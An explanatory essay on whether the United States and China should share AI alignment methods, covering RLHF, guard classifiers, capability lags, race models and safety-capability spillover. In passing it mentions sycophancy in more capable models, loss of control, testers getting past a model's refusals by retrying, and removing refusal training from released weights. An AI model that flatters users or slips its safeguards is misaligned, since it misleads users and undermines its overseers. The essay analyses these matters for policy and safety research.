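# Sharing AI alignment techniques with rival states

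## What can one state give another when it shares alignment techniques?

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. Alignment techniques are one kind of safety method, along with safety tests, filters and monitoring. Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced AI systems, and each government regards AI as critical to its contest with the other. But a bad enough AI failure in either country could do damage in the other, so some researchers have asked whether a state should share its safety methods with its rival while they compete.

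The United States set a partial precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. But a permissive action link is roughly a lock, whereas most alignment techniques are steps in making a model, so what a state could share depends on how developers make models.

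### How developers train a model

A large language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, set more or less at random. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the network, including web pages, books and computer code. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but does not consistently help users or refuse their requests.

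If a user asks a base model for an email that will trick an accountant into revealing her password, the model continues the request as if it were the start of a document. It may write the email, more requests of the same kind, or an angry forum reply, since all of these occur in text on the web.

Post-training, the later training that shapes a base model's behaviour, turns it into an assistant. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its standard form has three steps:

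1. People write good answers to a large set of sample requests, and developers train the base model to imitate them. For the password request, the writer might decline and offer to explain how staff can spot such an email.
2. The model produces two answers to the same request, and people mark the better one. Say answer A is a polished fraudulent email and answer B declines. Raters following the developer's instructions pick B. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They adjust it until the predicted chance that people prefer B to A, which is 1/(1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)), fits the choices people actually made. If B scores 1.9 and A scores 0.4, the predicted chance is about 82%.
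3. The model answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's weights towards answers that score well. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its behaviour after step 1, because training on the score alone tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

If the training works, the model declines the password request but still writes a sample email for a company that wants to train its staff. Some developers instead replace many of the raters with an AI model that judges by a written list of principles, and others train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

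Safety work continues once the model exists. Testers try to make it write the fraudulent email by disguising the request, for instance as a scene in a play. The developer may also add a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not, and watch for users who keep making such requests.

Nothing in the three steps fixes what the model will refuse. That comes from the raters' instructions, so a rival who adopts RLHF gets a way of instilling limits and chooses the limits itself. (RLHF also makes models perform better, and Bucknall and colleagues give it as their example of a safety technique with that side effect.)

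### Five things that can cross a border

The easiest thing to share is a published paper that describes a method and reports how well it worked. The paper doesn't provide the comparison data, reward model or trained weights. A developer must still write instructions for raters, hire them, build the training code and experiment to find settings that suit its own base model.

The best evidence on how long this takes concerns methods for making models more capable. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months. Even a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release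 would still need a training run of perhaps three months.

A developer can make a change faster if it is confined to post-training, because it can keep its existing base model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". These gains were in ability, but the company could also add a safety procedure in post-training if it wanted to.

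Sharing software saves the receiver some development work. An evaluation framework is a program for running standard tests of a model's abilities and safety. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes one called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes another called Project Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing general frameworks like these is unlikely to expose sensitive details of a state's own infrastructure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used Inspect to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The receiver must connect the framework to its own model and choose the tests. If the model writes the fraudulent email in a test, the developer still has to retrain the model and hold back its release in the meantime.

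A guard classifier is closer to the lock on the warhead, because the receiving state can place it in front of its own model without retraining anything. The state still has to pay for the computing power to run the classifier on every request, check that it works in users' languages, and decide how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it.

A state that shares model weights gives the receiver a finished model, refusals included, which the receiver can run immediately if it has the chips. This doesn't make the receiver's own models any safer. The receiver must either replace them with the foreign model or build on the foreign model with further training, which may erode its refusals. The weights also carry all the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that release is permanent.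 Monitoring, guard classifiers and bans on abusive users all depend on control over access, and people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Safety training data consists of the demonstrations and comparisons from the first two steps of RLHF, plus collections of requests that testers have used to get unsafe answers from a model. A developer that receives a good set of comparisons can train a reward model without collecting its own ratings. Before doing so, the developer should check whether it agrees with the foreign raters' choices and whether the requests resemble those of its own users. A developer can also train a model on a finished model's answers, which is called distillation.

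A state can also share its engineers' unwritten know-how, which is the hardest to send and may be worth the most. This includes how to word instructions so that two raters agree, which jumps in the reward score mean training has gone wrong, and how many refusals of harmless requests to tolerate. Such knowledge travels with people. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from AI in general, Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. A team at the lab introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced deep learning, and the lab's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found the Chinese AI company 01.AI. However, Epoch AI observes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, so much of what they learn stays there too. The receiving state also needs a team that can apply the advice to its own models.

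### Published, given or lost

Companies and universities own most of what a state might share, so a government usually shares it by permitting, paying for or arranging a transfer by someone else, and how it does so matters as much as what is transferred.

Publishing an alignment technique makes it available to everyone, including the rival state and criminals, and cannot be undone. But it requires no negotiation, and it lets outsiders look for faults in the work.

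A state can share material with a chosen rival that would be too dangerous to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such tests involve sensitive national security information, which could leak to the partner. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, still wants the two governments to share approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, but to keep to broader approaches where the technical detail is too risky. Sharing with one partner also lets the giver set terms or stop sharing.

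The last route is taking without the owner's consent, whether by stealing a model's weights, hiring an engineer who brings her former employer's secrets, or distilling a model against its owner's wishes. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. People who take things this way are more likely to want a model's programming skill than its habit of refusing. Someone who steals the weights also lacks the raters' instructions, the record of failed experiments and anyone to ask. A state would therefore be rash to count on leaks to spread its safety methods, even if they do spread its capabilities.

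### How far apart the rivals are

The estimates published in 2026 put Chinese systems months behind American ones. If the lag were many years, the newest safety methods would address skills Chinese systems did not yet have.

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Separately, Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, had lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. That gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the two groups are not identical, so the two averages are not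 interchangeable.

UK AISI tested only cyberattack skill. In July 2026 it estimated that the two leading open-weight models it tested, both Chinese, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

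How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the American frontier depends heavily on the choice of tests. The model was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek selected and reported, and five months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, it did worse than an American model that had been released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier at the time. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months, using tests in five fields, including some unpublished tests.

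Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and models tend to score lower on unpublished ones. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% and GPT-5.5 at 96% on a public set of science questions, but at 44% and 78% on its own unpublished programming test. The analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

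All these lags are measured between release dates, so they miss models a company has built but not released. They also measure only ability. For safety research there is no comparable figure, only Sheehan's judgement that technical work on frontier safety is long established in the United States and newer in China, though he warns that the next advance may well come from Chinese researchers. Still, a lag of four to eight months in ability means that Chinese developers soon face the hazards American developers have just faced, and a method that works on this year's American models could be useful in China within a year.

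### Why a method may arrive and go unused

Limited computing power is one obstacle to using a shared safety method. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. AI developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and fitting a safety method to a new model takes experiments too. A trial that used one percent of Anthropic's computing budget would use more than ten percent of the two companies' combined budget, and it would compete with trials meant to make their models more capable. American export controls on chips add to the shortage, so if the United States shares a method, it may also be restricting the chips needed to apply it. The shortage probably matters most for methods that need many trials on the largest models, since a guard classifier or a round of post-training takes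 far less computing power than pretraining.

A state can also provide staff. Someone at the receiving end must be able to tell whether the method has worked, because a model that refuses the plain password request may comply when the user rewords it. A newer field is likely to have fewer people with practice in finding such failures.

The receiver also has to want the result. Sheehan argues that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials treat safety as something to trade for looser chip controls, because work done as a "half-hearted concession" to another country will fail. A reluctant developer can install a guard classifier and set it to block almost nothing, or run the tests and release the model regardless. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its short cyber tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Methods for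 training firmer refusals were already in the open literature. The result does not show whether DeepSeek lacked the people or computing power to apply them, or had decided that firmer refusals were not worth the trouble.

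## Why would a state want its rival to have its safety methods, and when would that backfire?

A government that gives its rival a safety method helps a competitor, so it needs a selfish reason to do it. The usual reason is that some AI failures would also harm people outside the country that caused them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, gives several possible examples: the spread of dangerous biotechnology with AI's help, an international crisis set off by a faulty autonomous weapon, and a large accident caused by an AI system embedded in an important part of the world economy. People who worry about more advanced systems add loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. If a Chinese system caused any of these, Americans could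 be among the victims even if every American system worked perfectly.

### The case for sharing

In July 2026 Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own systems safer because it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other government does. The two would also tell each other about new threats and about good ways to detect and limit dangerous abilities. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and he doesn't ask either side to trust the other.

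His test case is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The numbers are hypothetical, and he doesn't say how to measure either one.

Sheehan also expects the talks themselves to reduce danger. A government that knows nothing about its rival's testing will assume that the rival has dropped safety to win, which is a reason to do the same. An American official can't take a Chinese official's word that China is testing for some risk. But a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem.

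Sharing a method also doesn't stop the giver from using it, because algorithms and software are what economists call non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The giver loses only whatever competitive advantage the method gave it.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), concluded that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't lead to too much openness about other things, because he thinks openness about code and algorithms could be dangerous. Suppose a finished AI system needs another six months of work before its developer can control it. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still come first. If published code has cut the lead to two months, the developer must either skip the work or be overtaken by a rival that may be less careful. A safety mechanism that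 slows the system down can force the same choice.

A state could also benefit from sharing its safety methods because researchers elsewhere, including in the rival state, may notice faults that the inventors overlooked. Developers find out fairly quickly if their system is less capable than they thought, but they can take much longer to find out that it is less safe.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Bostrom. It argues that states should publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests while keeping their capability research closed. The post claims that states would lose no strategic advantage by publishing, because alignment methods don't help anyone train a bigger model. But it then concedes that some methods, such as RLHF, improve both alignment and capability. For these, it recommends removing the details that help capability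 where possible, and otherwise accepting a small strategic loss. This weakens the case for always publishing, because a state would have to weigh even a small loss against the benefit.

### Better brakes and faster driving

RAND warns that sharing safety methods, which it calls "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations develop AI faster and more dangerously. American officials had the same worry about giving Pakistan permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Each weapon would be harder to fire without permission, but more would be ready to fire, and the officials thought the total risk might rise.

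The equivalent for AI could be a military system that picks targets. As long as it makes frequent mistakes, commanders keep it out of real operations. An alignment technique then makes the mistakes rarer, and the commanders connect the system to real weapons, where it still fails occasionally. The world may be less safe as a result, even though the system is safer. This is an example of risk compensation, where people take more risks because a safety measure has made each one smaller. RAND adds that a more reliable Chinese military AI would also be more formidable.

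RAND prefers that states avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as incident reporting, risk management and "red lines" for dangerous behaviour. But it admits that some of these discussions could have the same brakes effect, where better safety encourages a rival to move faster. This objection applies to any safety measure that works, so a state can't use it to decide what to share without some idea of how strongly the rival will respond.

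Some alignment researchers raise a different objection, that almost any insight about AI is dangerous to publish. They argue that making an advanced AI safe is harder than building one, and that far more people are working on building it. Most insights into how models work are useful for both. If so, publishing an insight mostly helps the people building AI, and safety research falls further behind.

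Other researchers reply that it is hard to advance capabilities by accident. AI developers already have more ideas than they can try, and they tend to ignore new ones that come without strong evidence. Secrecy also slows alignment research, because people can't correct or build on work they haven't seen. This reply is most convincing for loose ideas and least convincing for a tested method with code, which is what a state would want to share. Methods differ in how much they advance capabilities, so the objection justifies checking each one rather than refusing to share any.

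Defenders of sharing also say that Chinese researchers would discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The defenders' argument also limits the benefit of sharing. If the rival would have found the method in six months, sharing it brings the safety gain forward by only six months, the same as the capability gain.

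### A worked example

A made-up example shows how strong risk compensation has to be to cancel the benefit of sharing. Suppose that each time the rival deploys a risky new system, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries. A government might accept odds that high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who are afraid of falling behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Suppose also that the shared method cuts the chance by a quarter, to 7.5%, which is one way to read "25 percent safer".

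Suppose a shared safety method cuts the risk of catastrophe from each of a rival's deployments by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%. Over ten deployments, the rival's chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from about 35% (0.9^10) to about 46% (0.925^10). But the rival may deploy more often because each deployment is safer, and about 35% more deployments would cancel the whole benefit (ln 0.9 / ln 0.925 ≈ 1.35). The rival could also cancel it without deploying more often, by choosing more powerful systems. A system that would have carried a 13.3% risk without the method carries a 10% risk with it.

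For a single deployment with no risk compensation, the method removes 2.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If the giver counts a catastrophe as four times as bad as losing the race, that reduction is worth 4 × 2.5 = 10 points of winning probability. The giver should then share the method if doing so lowers its own chance of winning by less than 10 points.

The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

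- If the rival adopts the method only half the time, the benefit is worth 5 points. The cost may not halve, since a rival can learn something useful from a method without using it for safety.
- If the rival always adopts it but deploys 20% more often, the risk falls only from 10% to about 8.9%, and the benefit is worth about 4 points.
- If the giver thinks losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, the original benefit is worth only 2.5 points.

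By this reasoning, Sheehan's technique could easily be worth sharing, but his figures can't show that it is, because nobody knows how many percentage points a 2 percent more capable model would add to a rival's chance of winning.

The example leaves out several things. It slightly overstates the case for sharing, because the rival would win the race in some of the cases where the method prevents a catastrophe. If the rival would win half of them, the 10 points become 8.75. The example also treats the risk from each deployment as independent, but Bostrom points out that AI systems built from the same template might all contain the same flaw, and so might systems that rely on the same safety method. If the method were published, other countries and companies could use it too, and might become safer or more reckless as a result. Finally, the example holds the giver's behaviour fixed, whereas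 a real state might cut its precautions if its lead shrank.

### What the race models imply

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how racing teams choose their precautions. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains enmity as how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster, so the four-to-one weighting in the example above is an enmity of 0.25.

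When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but pressure from the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The runner-up could win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up stops undercutting when these values are equal, at s = Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.25 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

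Armstrong and colleagues did not include a shareable safety method, but the same reasoning can apply to one. If a method cuts the slowdown from precautions by a fifth, a team using it scores c − 0.8s. The table gives results for illustrative numbers.

| Who has the method | Leader's lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.10 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both teams | 0.10 | 0.5 | 50% |
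| Both teams, and it also makes the rival more capable | 0.08 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0% |

If both teams have the method, the race is safer than if neither has it, even though they still compete as hard as they can. This benefit disappears if sharing also shrinks the leader's lead by a fifth. The leader does best by keeping the method to itself, because it can then take full precautions and still win.

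That last result is a serious argument for secrecy, but it depends on the model's assumptions that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that the more capable team is certain to win. Neither assumption fits the United States and China very well, because Chinese companies release advanced models while they are behind, and they may not stay behind. A state has more reason to share its safety methods the more danger it sees in its rival's systems before the race ends, or the more likely it thinks the rival is to win.

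Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could also reduce enmity. In the example, reducing enmity from 0.25 to 0.2 would lower the risk from 60% to 50% without any safety method. However, they found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is a problem for technical exchanges, because engineers who discuss how they test a model may reveal how good it is. Sheehan wants each side to know more about the other's precautions, but it may be hard to learn about those without also learning about capabilities.

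In this model, a shared method always helps if the lead stays the same. A later work, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is less encouraging. It describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. The systems might not become safer, because developers can use the method to build something more powerful at the old level of risk.

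*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them. Making the technology safer has a direct benefit, but it also tempts a state to deploy a version it had been holding back. Sometimes the second effect is larger and the total risk goes up. The draft distinguishes this from moral hazard, where someone takes risks because another party will bear the harm. Here the state would still suffer from the disaster, but it accepts the risk because a disaster has become less likely.

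One surprising result in the draft is that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity is high. Bitter rivals have stronger reasons to deploy dangerous versions anyway. Once a state is using the most capable version it can build, it has nothing riskier to switch to, so making that version safer reduces the risk. A less hostile rival may be holding a system back because of the danger, and a partial fix could raise the total risk by making the rival willing to deploy it. So before sharing a method, a state would want to know what its rival has chosen not to deploy, and whether the method would change that decision.

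The models give different results when a shared method also helps the rival catch up. In the table above, a smaller lead means more danger. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, that holds if enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to win, and the risk falls when it catches up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case where competing AI companies publish every capability discovery at once. Since no company can get ahead, they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan warns that in practice companies publish late and only in part, and that the discoveries would also reach foreign rivals. A capability leak therefore reduces the giver's advantage, but it doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely.

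### How people behave in a race

States may not calculate like the players in these models, and there is very little direct evidence about how people respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

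The researchers expected players to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict unsafe choices either. The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In one analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other variables the analysis included. The researchers had not planned these analyses beforehand, so other experiments need to confirm the results.

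This offers tentative support for sharing. If people hardly notice the difference between a 60% risk and a 90% risk, a safety method that lowers the risk may not make them much more reckless. But the 10% group differed more from the other two, so a big enough reduction might still change behaviour. A player's setback also hurt only that player, whereas the case for sharing rests on disasters that hurt both sides. The findings about opponents may be more useful. If states respond to their rivals as players did to their opponents, a government that hands over a safety method while visibly cutting its own precautions could lose more through its example than it gains through the method.

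### Asking for restraint in return

Risk compensation happens because the rival is free to use its extra safety to move faster, so the state sharing the method could try to limit that freedom. Gan's model suggests that such a limit matters more than safety work alone. It follows three companies from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from another group's scenario and does not offer as an estimate. If every company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research extends the transition to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. The model covers companies rather than states, and its exact numbers depend heavily on its assumptions, but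 a shared method would have to be remarkably good to reduce the risk as much as slowing down does.

A state could share its safety methods only with the more careful developers in the rival state. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that this would make the race safer. In its model, subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably do so unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

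In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked at an explicit bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Cash payments often fail in the model, because once the leader is far enough ahead it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too big nor too small. It can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

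The draft models technology sharing in general and does not treat safety methods separately. Applying it to them is difficult because the laggard will want something valuable in return for its restraint. A method that made the laggard's systems more capable as well as safer would be attractive, but sharing it would shrink the leader's lead more. Sharing a pure safety method would reduce the lead very little, but a rival that cares mainly about winning might offer very little restraint in exchange.

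## Does a safety method also make the rival's AI more capable?

Capability spillover is the gain in general performance that a safety method brings to whoever adopts it. The best-known case is RLHF. Alignment researchers developed it as a step towards controlling advanced AI, and it became a standard part of building commercial chatbots.

### How alignment research ended up in chatbots

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought RLHF, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its actions, was the simplest plausible way to align one. He expected simple versions to run into problems eventually, because people can't always foresee consequences and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to stop. But the improvements he had in mind, such as AI systems that help the human judges, needed the same basic techniques. Before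 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked. A team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and others at the company later used the method in products.

Some people in AI safety think RLHF did more harm than good because it made AI more useful and profitable, which sped up the race. One critic argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3, which few people outside the field used, and ChatGPT, which set Google and Microsoft racing each other. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. He also doubted that other companies would have done the same work soon, since the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had largely built.

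In 2023 Christiano defended the work. He thought there was a real but modest difference between OpenAI's earlier model, trained to imitate good answers, and its later one, trained with RLHF. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, to easy access, and to the fact that the public hadn't yet noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He also objected to the $10 billion figure, because if every event of that size in AI's recent history got the same credit, the total would far exceed all the investment there was to explain. His own "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

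Both figures are guesses by people with a side in the argument, and they partly measure different things. Christiano compares the quality of the two models' answers. His critic mostly argues that RLHF, even if it barely changes what a model can do, may make the model pleasant enough to sell, and that the revenue then pays for more chips and researchers. A state that shares a safety method could cause either effect. Capability tests can detect better answers, but they will miss a method that only helps the rival find customers.

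It is too late to withhold RLHF itself from China. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with a reward model to train V3, released in December 2024. It reported that this training brought the model closer to human preferences and also raised its benchmark scores.

### What Chinese developers did with Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF that Anthropic published in 2022, an AI model with a list of written principles replaces many of the human raters. Developers can train a reward model on the AI model's judgements as they would on human ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field. The AI model can also criticise its own answers and improve them.

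Anthropic introduced the method to make models harmless, but it works with other principles too. In the earlier password example, answer A was a polished fraudulent email and answer B was a refusal. If the principle is "prefer the answer that gives less help to a fraudster", the judge should pick B. If the developer changes that sentence to "prefer the clearer and more complete answer" and keeps all the code, the judge may well pick A.

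The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's use of Constitutional AI. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek could often check answers by rule, for instance by running the code. For open-ended requests, it used Constitutional AI, with V3's own votes on answers as feedback. DeepSeek says this had "notable alignment effects", but the improvement it names is in subjective evaluations, which measure how much a judge likes the answers. Its description of the method doesn't list the principles used. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares answers to everyday requests, V3 scored 70.0 against 50.5 for its predecessor. The two models differed in many other ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to Constitutional AI.

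The only safety score in DeepSeek's account of post-training comes from RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek tested V3 with a single judgement per question and again with a majority of six votes. Voting raised its score from 87.0 to 89.5 on safety questions and from 84.3 to 89.2 on reasoning questions, so the same technique improved its judgement of reasoning about twice as much as its judgement of safety. Because V3's votes were used in its own training, better judgement of reasoning could also make it better at reasoning. The scores measure V3 only as a judge, so they don't show how often it refuses dangerous requests.

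Moonshot used a similar method for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. On its Kimi website, the company gives writing a research report as a typical task whose result can't be checked automatically. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes the procedure. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge answers, using a mix of public and in-house preference data. One copy of K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another compared the answers in pairs against written rubrics, including one for clarity and relevance. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot also kept updating the judge with results from tasks that do have right answers, so that its scoring of essays would be based partly on results that can be checked.

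Moonshot handled safety prompts separately. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the company's technical report, an attack model generated prompts meant to make a target model misbehave, and a judge model marked each attempt as a success or failure. Moonshot used AI judges for both quality and safety, but it used the procedure closest to Constitutional AI mainly for quality.

DeepSeek names Constitutional AI as its source. The only evidence that Moonshot's K2 drew on it is a resemblance, and by mid-2025 Moonshot could have found the idea in many places. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, recommends rubrics that cover accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, with a weight for each. A developer who adopts such a rubric chooses the weight for safety and could set it to zero.

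These two cases suggest that a safety method that also makes AI much more capable needs little help to spread to other countries, because developers there want it for their own reasons. They may then rarely use it for the purpose the giver had in mind.

### Measuring the spillover

A government would prefer measurements to anecdotes about two companies. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the related question of whether tests meant to measure safety really measure general ability. If they do, a company can train a bigger model, get higher safety scores and advertise them as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

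They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is its result on that combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

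They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. With n models, this is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models. If a safety test ranks them in the same order as the capability score but swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. If the models ranked first to fifth in capability come fourth, second, fifth, first and third in safety, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −30%.

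For comparison, pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. They scored every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
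| MT-Bench | A judge likes its answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get past its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

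Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked general ability. These included tests of alignment with human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, although the chat models had been further trained to follow instructions. This gives Christiano some support, since it suggests that a stronger base model can matter more to people's preferences than the training that follows.

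A state could use these results to decide which safety problems to help a rival solve. If a property improves as models become more capable, the rival will get much of that improvement without help. The more capable models in the study were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons, so a rival that builds larger models may make both problems worse. A method that fixes either one gives the rival a safety improvement it would not get from building larger models alone.

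But these correlations compare models that differ in size, training data and much else, so they don't measure how much a particular method adds to capability. Teaching a model ethics may not make it better at mathematics, even though the correlation on ETHICS is high. Some defences against jailbreaks may also add to capability, despite the low correlation on jailbreaks.

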